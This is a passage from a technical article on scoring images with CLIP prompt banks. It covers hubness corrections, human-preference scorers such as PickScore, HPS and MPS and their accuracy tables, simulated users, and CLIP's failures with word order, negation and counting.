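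A researcher can also measure the bias and remove it. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, developed such a correction, QB-Norm, for finding videos and images from text. Their hubs were videos that came up for many unrelated searches. They compared each video with a large set of sample searches, the query bank, and reduced its score if it matched many of them. In a prompt bank, the roles are reversed. The prompts are the possible hubs, and a set of reference images x₁, x₂, … takes the place of the sample searches. The corrected share of prompt k is proportional to

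exp(sₖ/τ) / Σᵢ exp( s(xᵢ, cₖ)/τ )

The denominator is large for a prompt that is close to many reference images. A simpler version subtracts each prompt's average cosine similarity to the reference images. This removes m·q exactly if m, the average image embedding, is computed from the same images.

For example, suppose the average cosine over the reference images is 0.24 for "a beautiful photo" and 0.21 for "an ugly photo". An image with cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 scores 0.88 without the correction. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.01 for "beautiful" and 0.02 for "ugly", so the corrected score is 0.27. The correction doesn't change the order of images for a single antonym pair, but it can in larger banks and in averages of several pair scores.

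In a video search test, QB-Norm raised the rate at which the right video came first from 14.9% to 17.3%, using 60,000 captions from the training set as the query bank. With a bank of 5,000 film scene descriptions, a basic form of the correction lowered the rate to 11.6%, because the descriptions matched only a small subset of the videos and so failed to reveal the hubs. Bogolin and colleagues kept the rate at 14.9% with this bank by applying the correction only when the top result was a hub that the bank had detected. This suggests building a preference bank from reference images similar to the images being scored. A later method, *Balance Act* (2023), adds a second bank made up of the kind of item being searched for, which here would mean extra prompts.

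Closing the modality gap can create new hubs. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied a correction that moves all image embeddings towards the average text and all text embeddings towards the average image. For each class prompt, it adds the same bias to the score for every image, favouring prompts that lie nearer to the average text than to the average image. Small corrections often improved accuracy. At the worst setting, 33,804 predictions across ten datasets went from right to wrong, and on average 67% of a dataset's new errors went to five classes. The pattern also appeared in two larger CLIP models. Subtracting the estimated bias recovered part of the lost accuracy on most datasets.

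### Fitting prompts to human judgements

None of these corrections shows which words match people's preferences. A researcher who has some human ratings or choices can use them to guide the prompts directly.

The most flexible option is to learn the prompts, as Wang and colleagues did for CLIP-IQA+. They used CoOp, which replaces a prompt's fixed word vectors with adjustable ones, and trained these for 100,000 steps on the KonIQ-10k ratings. Learning the prompts also raised the rank correlation on TID2013, a set of images with artificial distortions, from 0.51 to 0.632. MUSIQ, a full network trained on KonIQ-10k, reached 0.578 on the same set.

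A little algebra shows how the learned prompts can do so much with so few changes. A two-prompt score ranks images by

s₁ − s₂ = v·(c₁ − c₂)

so it depends only on how far each image embedding v lies along one direction, c₁ − c₂. CLIP-IQA+ owes its higher correlations to a better direction. The drawback is that learned prompts no longer correspond to readable sentences, so a researcher can't inspect them for unwanted meanings.

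Weighting keeps the sentences readable. The researcher writes K prompts, gives each a weight wₖ and predicts people's choices between images a and b with

P(a beats b) = σ( Σₖ wₖ [ sₖ(a) − sₖ(b) ] )

The weights can be fitted in the same way as τ, and they make a separate temperature unnecessary. An antonym pair is the special case with weights of 1/τ and −1/τ. Duplicate prompts do little harm here, because they can split one weight without changing the prediction. The fit can reveal mistakes, for example by giving a positive weight to a prompt meant to describe something unwanted. However, weight can shift between similar prompts with little effect on the predictions, so a single weight doesn't reliably show how much people care about the property its prompt describes. With many prompts and few choices, the weights will also fit noise, which a penalty on large weights helps to limit.

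With little data, it is simpler to write several complete banks and keep the one that best predicts people's choices, but the chosen bank's measured accuracy will be too high. Suppose 50 banks each truly predict 60% of choices, and the researcher tests them on 200 choices. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 68% on average, even though it is no better than the others. Real banks get many of the same choices wrong, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The researcher should therefore pick the bank on one set of choices and measure its accuracy on another that wasn't used to write, weight or select the prompts.

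## How well the scores predict what people choose

A bank score can predict people's choices only if its prompts describe what people want. This is hard to test because researchers use the word "preference" for at least three things. Suppose someone asks a generator for "a lighthouse at dusk", gets two pictures and picks the second. They may have rejected the first because it shows a lighthouse at noon, because the tower bends in the middle, or because it looks like a photograph and they like watercolours. These reasons concern fit to the request, visual quality and personal taste, and the choice alone doesn't show which applied.

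The user's own prompt describes the request, and "a beautiful photo" is meant to describe visual quality. A prompt bank that scores an image the same for every user can't account for differences in taste.

### Four studies from 2023

In 2023, researchers published four large collections of people's choices between generated images and measured how often CLIP predicted those choices. CLIP's prediction was the image with the highest cosine similarity to the user's prompt. The researchers also trained a model on part of each collection and tested it on the rest.

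Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, gathered 25,205 choices by 2,659 people from a Discord server. A user typed a prompt, a bot usually returned four images, and the user sent one back for refinement. These choices are an imperfect sign of preference, because a user may pick the most promising image rather than the best one. The researchers trained a model, Human Preference Score (HPS), on about 20,000 of the choices and tested it on the other 5,000.

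For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app that showed users two images for each prompt. The user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the loser. The researchers trained PickScore on 583,747 comparisons and tested it on 500, each with a prompt from a different user. A prediction earned half a point if the user or the model, but not both, declared a tie, so the chance level is 56.8%, not 50%. The researchers measured human performance by asking friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices from the prompt and images, without knowing what the users had hoped to see.

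For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues hired annotators through a data annotation company to rate each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then rank the images made from the same prompt. This produced 136,892 comparisons. The test set contains 6,399 of them, all from annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers, so its labels are probably cleaner than average.

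For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues employed 57 contractors, who made 798,090 comparisons. The instructions mentioned fit to the prompt and both "universal and personal" aesthetic appeal, so the contractors had to weigh all three in a single ranking.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The "People" column shows how often one person predicted or agreed with another's choice.

| Dataset | Test choices | Chance | People | Untuned CLIP | Tuned model |
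|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 5,000 | 26.1 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 43.5 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 500 | 56.8 | 68.0 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| ImageReward | 6,399 | 50.0 | 65.3 | 54.8 | 65.1 |
| HPS v2 | 153,000 | 50.0 | 78.1 | 65.1 | 83.3 |

CLIP beat chance on every dataset, but not by much. It closed 43% of the gap between chance and human agreement on HPS, 36% on Pick-a-Pic, 32% on ImageReward and 54% on HPS v2. The tuned models closed nearly all of the gap or exceeded human agreement.

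A model can match a person's choice more often than another person does, because it can learn what the majority chooses. If 78% of people prefer one of two images, a model that always picks that image matches a random person's choice 78% of the time, while two random people agree only 66% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman", by which they mean that it predicts a user's choice better than an outsider who doesn't know what the user had in mind.

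With 500 test comparisons, each Pick-a-Pic result has a standard error of about two percentage points, so CLIP's lead over chance and PickScore's lead over the human experts could both be sampling error. The 83.3% for HPS v2 is somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by accuracy on the same test set. Tuning explains most of ImageReward's lead over CLIP, since a CLIP model that Xu and colleagues trained on the same choices as ImageReward reached 63.0%. It doesn't explain the whole lead, because ImageReward is built on BLIP, a different image-text model.

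CLIP also ranked whole generators poorly, even though averaging over many images can cancel out errors on single pairs. Kirstain and colleagues used about 14,000 user choices to rate 45 generator configurations with the Elo system from chess, then repeated the rating with each model's predictions. CLIP's ratings correlated with the users' ratings at 0.313, and PickScore's at 0.790. In a smaller test by Xu and colleagues with six generators, the rank correlation with human judgement was 0.60 for CLIP and 1.00 for ImageReward, although the researchers themselves were the judges. CLIP ranked Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, while the judges ranked it fourth. CLIP's top four generators had average cosines between 0.268 and 0.277.

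CLIP did little better at picking a single image. For each of 100 prompts, Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images and had each scorer choose one. Human judges preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP's in 71.3% of cases, and to a random image made from the user's plain prompt in 71.4%. By this indirect comparison, choosing from 100 images with CLIP was no better than taking one random image from the plain prompt. A random pick from all 100 images did worse, losing to PickScore's choice 82.0% of the time. Most of those images came from prompts padded with phrases such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning", which apparently made the images less appealing on average.

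### What the tests imply for a bank of quality prompts

All four studies used CLIP to compare images with the user's prompt, so their figures measure how well an image's match to the request predicts what people choose. None of them tested how well a prompt bank such as "Good photo." against "Bad photo." predicts those choices.

The aesthetic predictor from LAION, the group behind the LAION datasets, is a better guide to what a bank could achieve. It is a small network trained on people's ratings, and its only input is CLIP's embedding of the image. Like a fixed bank, it scores an image without using the user's request. The table compares its accuracy with CLIP's, as reported in each dataset's own paper.

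| Dataset | Chance | CLIP with the user's prompt | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 26.1 | 32.9 | 31.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | 50.0 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| HPS v2 | 50.0 | 65.1 | 76.8 |

On HPS v2, the predictor beat CLIP by almost 12 points without seeing the prompt, so CLIP's image embeddings contain information about people's choices that similarity to the user's prompt doesn't capture. An antonym pair might recover some of it, but CLIP-IQA improved a lot with learned prompts, which suggests that plain wording would miss much of it.

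The predictor's advantage probably depends on how much the images differ in quality. The HPS v2 test set mixes images from nine generators of very different quality, so visual quality alone can settle many of the comparisons. The other datasets consist mostly of images from Stable Diffusion and its relatives, which look more alike. On those datasets, the predictor's results range from chance to a few points above CLIP. A bank of quality prompts would probably also do well at telling a weak generator from a strong one, but badly at choosing between two images from the same generator.

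A fixed bank also doesn't measure whether an image shows what the user asked for. A flawless picture of a dog may get a high score even if the user asked for a lighthouse. A researcher can reduce this problem by combining the bank's gap with the image's cosine similarity to the user's prompt, using weights fitted to people's choices.

TextNorm's banks of altered requests improved agreement with people's labels on generated images, but those labels mainly reflected how well the image matched the request. For banks of quality prompts, the main evidence is CLIP-IQA's correlations on photographs.

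The public Pick-a-Pic data makes a direct test simple. A researcher could compute the gap between the similarity scores for "Good photo." and "Bad photo." for both images in each pair, then count how often the user chose the image with the larger gap. The results could be compared with those from CLIP with the user's prompt and from the aesthetic predictor. Without such a test, applying CLIP-IQA's results to choices between generated images is an extrapolation.

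### Naming the aspect in words

In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected separate ratings of fit and quality for 918,315 pairs of images. Three annotators rated each image in a pair from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail, fit to the prompt and overall quality. The table shows how often each scorer picked the image that people rated higher.

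| Scorer | Fit to the prompt | Aesthetics | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.7 | 68.1 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 69.4 | 82.9 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| PickScore | 70.9 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
| MPS | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 74.2 |

CLIP judged the fit between image and prompt almost as well as MPS, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on these ratings. CLIP's accuracy was 19 points lower for overall quality than for fit. Its weak results in the 2023 studies therefore seem to come less from misjudging fit than from the many choices people made for other reasons. PickScore, trained on overall choices, predicted overall ratings better than CLIP but was 12 points worse at predicting fit.

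MPS, short for Multi-dimensional Preference Score, produces a separate score for each aspect. Along with the image and the user's prompt, it takes a list of words that names the aspect:

- **Aesthetics:** light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance, artistry
- **Detail:** shape, face, hair, hands, limbs, structure, instance, texture
- **Fit:** quantity, attributes, position, number, location

For the overall score, the list contains all of these words.

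The model first encodes the image, the prompt and the list with CLIP, keeping a vector for each image patch and each word. It then computes how relevant each word of the prompt is to the words on the list, using a similarity measure that it learned in training. Prompt words below a threshold are masked, so they get no weight in the next step, where the image patches are combined with the remaining words. The score is the dot product of the combined vector f and the prompt's embedding t, multiplied by a learned number α:

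score = α (f · t)

For example, for the prompt "a black alpaca wearing pink suit eating fancy food, inside a restaurant", MPS gives weight to "pink" when scoring aesthetics, to "pink suit" and "inside" when scoring fit, and to "alpaca" and "fancy food" when scoring detail.

Adding the mask raised accuracy from 58.8% for detail, 71.8% for aesthetics and 73.0% for fit to between 83.9% and 85.2%, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, to 74.2%. Some of the improvement on the three aspects is unsurprising, because a model without the word list gives an image the same score whichever aspect the annotators were judging. But separate models trained for each aspect were also less accurate than MPS, by 3 to 8 points on the individual aspects.

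In MPS, a short text selects which aspect of an image to score, but the model learned what counts as good from people's ratings. The word "light" on its list doesn't specify whether an image should be bright or dark. A prompt bank has no ratings to learn from, so its prompts have to specify both the aspect and which direction is better. MPS is therefore only weak evidence that untuned CLIP can score lighting using a phrase such as "beautiful light".

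### Richer images with lower scores

Even scorers trained on people's choices may undervalue images that contain more than the user asked for. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 800 short prompts and used language models to add details of style, lighting and texture. They generated images from both versions with six generators and compared the scores. The table shows the average scores for four of the generators, with the short prompts' result first.

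| Generator | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.69 → 20.40 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.367 → 0.338 | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.85 → 21.79 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.356 → 0.334 | 1.038 → 0.955 | 21.95 → 21.85 | 6.40 → 6.70 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 → 0.326 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.02 → 21.90 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

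CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 gave the richer images lower average scores for all six generators, while the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, gave them higher scores for all six.

Ba and colleagues explain this by splitting the information in an image v into two parts. One part, I(v;t), is what the image shares with the text t. The other, I(v|t), is everything else in the image, such as its atmosphere and background. They propose that CLIP's score behaves roughly like

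CLIP(v,t) ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · [ I(v;t) + I(v|t) ] )

Image detail that the text doesn't mention increases only the denominator, so it lowers the score. Suppose the text contains 4 units of information. A plain image shares 3 of them and has 6 units of its own, so it scores 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.50. A richer image shares 3.2 units and has 12.8 of its own, so it scores 3.2/√(4 × 16) = 0.40, even though it matches more of the text. Preference-tuned models start from CLIP or BLIP, and Ba and colleagues argue that these models inherit the problem.

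The formula is only an analogy, because CLIP computes a cosine between two vectors and doesn't measure information. A simpler possible explanation for the lower scores is that an expanded prompt leads the generator to drop or change part of the original request, although Ba and colleagues filtered the prompts to prevent this.

The effect is also small for PickScore. On its Bradley–Terry scale, the average drops for the six generators correspond to win probabilities of 43% to 49% for the image with added detail, slightly below the 50% that would indicate no preference.

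Whether people prefer the richer images is less clear than the scores suggest. To train a new scorer, Ba and colleagues made 360,000 images from expanded prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They grouped each one with two older images from Pick-a-Pic, one that a user had chosen and one the user had rejected, and labelled the new image the best of the three. Experts checked whether a sample met the prompt requirements, but no one voted on whether each new image was better than the older two. Annotators later preferred images from a generator trained with the new scorer to those from the original generator, which indirectly supports the labels.

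The next table gives each scorer's accuracy on these triplets. The first column uses real human choices, and the second uses the assumed ranking.

| Scorer | Chosen image above rejected image | New image above chosen image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPS v2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Ba and colleagues' combined scorer | 66.4 | 100 |

PickScore ranked the new image above the older favourite three times out of four, so it doesn't generally give higher scores to plain images. The combined scorer's 100% may come partly from detecting Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, since that model generated all the new ones. The combined scorer was 8 percentage points less accurate than PickScore at predicting real human choices.

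The combined scorer still has a useful design. It multiplies a quality score based on the image alone by a fit score from a model whose training targets stop rising once an image matches the text well enough. This makes fit a requirement to meet rather than something to maximise.

In a bank of quality prompts, extra detail in an image might raise or lower the score. If detail shrinks all of an image's cosines by 10%, cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 become 0.225 and 0.207, and the bank score at τ = 0.01 falls from 0.88 to 0.86. But CLIP may also associate rich lighting and texture with "a beautiful photo", which would widen the gap between the two cosines. Ba and colleagues compared images with descriptions of content, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

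### Scorers built on larger models

By 2025, researchers had begun to replace CLIP in preference scorers with large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and can follow written instructions. *HPSv3* (2025) describes one such scorer. The table compares it with earlier scorers on two of the 2023 test sets.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | HPS v2 test set |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8 | 65.1 |
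| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 |
| HPS | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 |
| HPS v2 | – | 83.3 |
| MPS | – | 83.5 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 85.4 |

These figures come from several papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. For example, Zhang and colleagues report 71.2% for CLIP on the HPS v2 test set, six points more than Wu and colleagues report, possibly because the two groups used different checkpoints.

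HPSv3 improved on the best earlier scorers by about two points on each of these tests. There may be little room left to improve on the HPS v2 test set, because a single person agrees with the average ranking of ten annotators 85.0% of the time. The difference was larger on HPDv3, a newer and harder test set, where HPSv3 reached 76.9%. Its reported lead there was 19.3% over HPS v2 and 17.2% over PickScore. The older models therefore scored about 64% and 66% if these margins are relative, or about 58% and 60% if they are percentage points.

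HPSv3 also ranked image generators in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94. Its Kendall correlation of 0.82 means it ordered about 91% of generator pairs correctly. CLIP had the weakest correlation of the scorers compared. Like the 2023 results, these newer ones indicate that how well an image fits the user's prompt is a poor substitute for preference.

Better accuracy within a prompt doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts with several generators and found that the average PickScore depended more on the prompt than on the generator. This is partly because PickScore was trained on pairs of images from the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. A PickScore of 22 for a lighthouse and 21 for a dog therefore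 doesn't mean people would like the lighthouse more. A fixed bank at least scores both images against the same prompts, although the images' subjects can still affect the scores.

A general multimodal model can also judge images without any training on people's choices. The researcher gives it the images and describes what to look for and, unlike with a prompt bank, what to ignore. The model's answers still need checking against human choices, just as CLIP's scores do.

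### Simulated users

Researchers need many choices from each person to adapt a generator to individual taste, but they can simulate users instead of collecting these choices. A simulated user is a formula that scores images, and the image with the higher score counts as the user's choice. If the formula is a bank score, the score matches the simulated user's preference perfectly by definition. Such an experiment can test whether a method learns a known preference from a limited number of choices, but not whether real people have that preference.

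In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used both simulated and real users. They defined five simulated users by giving different weights to five scores: CLIP similarity, the aesthetic predictor, colourfulness, HPS v2 and PickScore. Each simulated user chose between the images in 200 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. The researchers fitted the weights to 100 of these choices with the Bradley–Terry model and predicted the other 100.

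The fitted weights predicted about 90% of the held-out choices, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single score. But some of the weights were far from the true ones. The table shows one user for whom the predictions were 88.7% accurate.

| | CLIP | Aesthetic | Colour | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Fitted weight | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

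The fit doubled PickScore's weight and removed the aesthetic predictor. This is probably because the scores overlap, so weight can shift between them as it can between similar prompts.

For the real users, Bai and colleagues took the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic's training data and held out 50 choices from each. They also replaced the five scores with 50 new ones from a small network on top of SigLIP, which they had trained on people's choices and on labels for visual attributes such as art style and mood. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, and a single set of weights shared by all users predicted 69.5%. The difference of almost eight points is an estimate of how much individual taste adds, at least for these very active users. A fixed bank can't capture it because it ranks images the same way for everyone.

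Accuracy was 13 points lower for real users than for simulated ones, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. One likely cause is that people are inconsistent. If a method recovers a user's true ranking for 90% of pairs, and the user goes against that ranking at random in 16% of choices, the method would predict about 77% of the choices. Another likely cause is that people care about things that none of the scores measure. The simulated users never contradicted themselves and cared only about the five scores that the method could use.

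A simulation can be more realistic if it includes random choices and gives the simulated user a preference that the method can't represent exactly. Basing the simulated user and the method on different models also helps. If both use the same CLIP checkpoint, they share its mistakes, so the method can succeed by reproducing them.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether personal weights lead to better images. They adjusted the random noise that Stable Diffusion 3.5 starts from to raise each real user's predicted score, and generated ten images per user. GPT-5.5, a multimodal model from OpenAI, then wrote a profile of each user's taste from ten of their past choices and judged which of two images suited the profile better, with instructions to ignore image quality. It chose the personalised image over the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons.

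General scorers showed no such improvement, with the personalised image getting the higher CLIP score in 49.1% of pairs and the higher PickScore in 47.6%. This is consistent with the images having moved towards individual tastes without getting better in general. But the 63.0% is a model's estimate of what the users would like. The 631 people made their choices in 2023 and never saw the new images, so we don't know whether they would have preferred them.

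## Descriptions that CLIP reads wrongly

A bank score relies on the cosine between an image and a text rising as the text describes the image better. This mostly holds for short phrases that name what a picture shows, but it often fails when the meaning depends on how the words fit together. A portrait photographer may want "a sharp face on a blurred background" but not "a blurred face on a sharp background". The two prompts contain the same words, and CLIP has trouble telling such pairs apart.

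### Why training rarely requires word order

CLIP is trained to pick out each image's caption from the others in the batch. If the image shows a horse eating grass, the other captions are about unrelated things such as lighthouses or soup, so the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right one. Learning which of them eats the other would hardly lower the loss, because the batch almost never contains "the grass is eating the horse".

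In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in every caption of two standard collections and tested how well CLIP and similar models matched the captions with pictures. Most of the models lost little accuracy. Cutting each picture into nine patches and rearranging them also did little harm.

If a text encoder ignored word order completely, two captions with the same words would get the same embedding, so their cosines with any image would be equal. A bank of those two captions would then score every image at 0.5, whatever the temperature.

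Adding a reordered caption to the batch for each image could discourage the encoder from ignoring word order during training. An order-blind encoder would then give the true caption at most half of the softmax probability, so its loss for that image could not fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Without the reordered caption, the loss could come close to zero.

### Tests with reordered captions

For *Winoground* (2022), Thrush, Jiang and colleagues had four experts create 400 examples, each with two images and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption puts a tree in a shopping cart and the second puts the cart in the tree. The table gives the percentage of examples that people and CLIP got right.

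| | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | All comparisons right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

CLIP did worse than chance at choosing images, and a little algebra suggests why. Let v₁ and v₂ be the image embeddings and c₁ and c₂ the embeddings of their captions. Choosing the right image for both captions requires

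c₁·(v₁ − v₂) > 0 and c₂·(v₁ − v₂) < 0

If c₁ and c₂ are nearly equal, the two products usually have the same sign, so CLIP scores the same image higher for both captions. Random guessing would sometimes pick a different image for each caption. A researcher who generates several images from one prompt and keeps the one with the highest CLIP score relies on this kind of comparison.

CLIP did much better on 26 examples in which the swap also changes the role or form of the words, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". It chose the right caption for both images in 81% of them, compared with 77% for people.

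Some Winoground examples are difficult for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger and simpler test called ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. In its two main parts, the model is given one image and must choose between a true caption and a swapped one, so chance is 50%. CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time when the swap reversed a relation, as with the horse and the grass, and 62% of the time when it exchanged attributes, as when "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door".

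But "the open cat" is odd enough to reject without the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, showed how serious this flaw is by running two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, on ten tasks from ARO and two similar tests. On nine of the tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

SugarCrepe corrects this with false captions that sound natural. For instance, "a woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" becomes "an elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". ChatGPT wrote the false captions, people removed any that were actually true, and the researchers balanced the remaining 7,512 examples so that the two text-only models scored about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

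| How the false caption differs | People | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| One attribute replaced | 99 | 79 | 88 |
| One relation replaced | 97 | 65 | 75 |
| An object added | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| An attribute added | 99 | 72 | 85 |
| Two objects swapped | 99 | 60 | 62 |
| Two attributes swapped | 100 | 62 | 75 |

CLIP handles a changed word in a description much better than a changed arrangement, and the larger OpenCLIP model does barely better when objects are swapped. An antonym pair such as "Good photo." and "Bad photo." changes one attribute, so it avoids CLIP's weakest cases.

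### Training on reordered captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried the remedy that the loss calculation suggests by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on batches that included a swapped version of every caption, along with images similar to those already in the batch. False captions made for this purpose are called hard negatives. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63% to 81% and on its attributes from 62% to 71%, with no substantial drop in performance on ordinary tasks.

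Hsieh and colleagues found that the gains from training on swapped captions mostly disappear when the false captions in the test sound natural. They fine-tuned one model with swapped captions as hard negatives and another without them. On swaps made by simple rules, as in the earlier tests, the model trained with hard negatives scored 94% and the other scored 69%. On the more natural swaps in their SugarCrepe benchmark, the scores were 76% and 71%.

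The model had apparently learned to recognise awkward sentences. It can lower its training loss by moving the embeddings of such sentences away from images in general, without encoding who is standing behind the fence. Hard negatives therefore need to be as fluent and plausible as the true captions.

### Negation

People often describe quality by naming an absent fault, as in "a photo without blur", but CLIP handles such prompts badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested this with NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples covering photographs, videos and medical scans.

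In one of its two tasks, the model must match an image to one of four captions, which say that certain objects are present, that others are absent, or both. Random guessing would score 25%, and the best result among five CLIP models of the same size was 39%, from OpenAI's original model on the COCO photographs.

On another set of photographs, VOC2007, the same model chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer named something present, and 3% of the time when it named something absent. For a picture of a cat with no dog in it, "This image does not include a dog" is true and "This image does not include a cat" is false. If the model ignores "not", the false caption fits better because it mentions the cat. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake.

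NegBench's other task is to find images for searches such as "a beach with no people". Adding a negated phrase to COCO captions reduced how often CLIP ranked the right image in its top five, from 54.8% to 48.0%. This drop is smaller because the rest of the caption still helps identify the image.

One likely cause is that training captions rarely include negations, since people usually describe what a picture shows. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain one.

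In a prompt bank, a negated prompt can reward the fault it was meant to exclude. In this invented example, the unwanted prompt is always "an ugly photo" and τ is 0.01:

| Wanted prompt | Image | Cosine with wanted prompt | Cosine with "an ugly photo" | Bank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo without blur" | Sharp | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| "a photo without blur" | Blurry | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
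| "a sharp photo" | Sharp | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| "a sharp photo" | Blurry | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The word "blur" draws the first prompt towards blurry images, so the blurry one wins. With "a sharp photo", the sharp image wins.

Pairing "a photo without blur" with "a photo with blur" causes a different problem. Let c be the embedding of the second prompt and c + r that of the first, so that r is the change made by replacing "with" with "without". For an image v, the gap is

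v·(c + r) − v·c = v·r

The part the two prompts share cancels, so the order of the images depends only on r. If the change in wording barely moves the embedding, or moves it in a direction unrelated to sharpness, that order is close to arbitrary.

A bank doesn't need negated prompts. The researcher can use "a blurry photo" as an unwanted prompt, and the minus sign in s₁ − s₂ makes a close match lower the score. This also works for faults with no convenient opposite, such as a watermark. Words like "noise-free" may cause similar trouble to negated prompts, because they also name the fault. It is safer to use "clean", although that word is ambiguous, or to make "a noisy photo" an unwanted prompt.

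### Repairs for negation

Alhamoud and colleagues tried to teach CLIP negation by fine-tuning it on CC12M, a collection of about 10 million image-text pairs. They used a language model to write extra captions that mention absent objects, and an object detector to check that those objects were absent. The table gives results on COCO for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The retrieval columns show how often the right image ranked in the top five.

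| Fine-tuning data | Retrieval | Retrieval with negation | Four-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CC12M's own captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Captions with negation and four-way questions | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary captions produced about two thirds of the largest improvement in retrieval with negation, and adding negated captions produced the rest. The negated captions were essential for the four-way choice, but the model still chose wrongly almost half the time, even after training on questions in the same format as the test.

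Fine-tuning can also replace one error with another. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) describes CoN-CLIP, an earlier model trained to give an image lower similarity to captions that deny what the image shows. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP separates negated captions from positive ones but gives all negated captions, such as "no dog" and "no car", nearly the same embedding.

Researchers published several other repairs in 2026. *Not Just What's There* warns that fine-tuning may damage what CLIP already knows, so it leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a separate component for negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* identifies a direction in CLIP's embedding space that corresponds to negation, and uses it to adjust embeddings without further training. *Know-Thy-Not*, published in October, also avoids training. *Negation Through Affirmation* followed in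 November. For a fixed bank of quality prompts, rewriting the prompts is simpler than any of these repairs.

### Counts and positions

Few training batches contain two captions that differ only in a number or a position, so training does little to teach CLIP these distinctions either. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, labelled each Winoground example with the skills it requires. CLIP ViT-L/14 got every comparison right on only 7.8% of the examples that involve counting, such as "three white and two brown eggs", compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

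Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP on the spatial relations in ARO, such as "behind" and "to the right of". Averaged over these relations, CLIP scored the true caption higher than the reversed one 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP, another image-text model, reached 66%.

These errors matter for banks of altered requests, such as one that contrasts "a photo of two dogs" with "a photo of three dogs". CLIP makes this distinction poorly, so the preference-tuned models that Kim and colleagues used in TextNorm were a better choice than plain CLIP.

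### The 77-token limit

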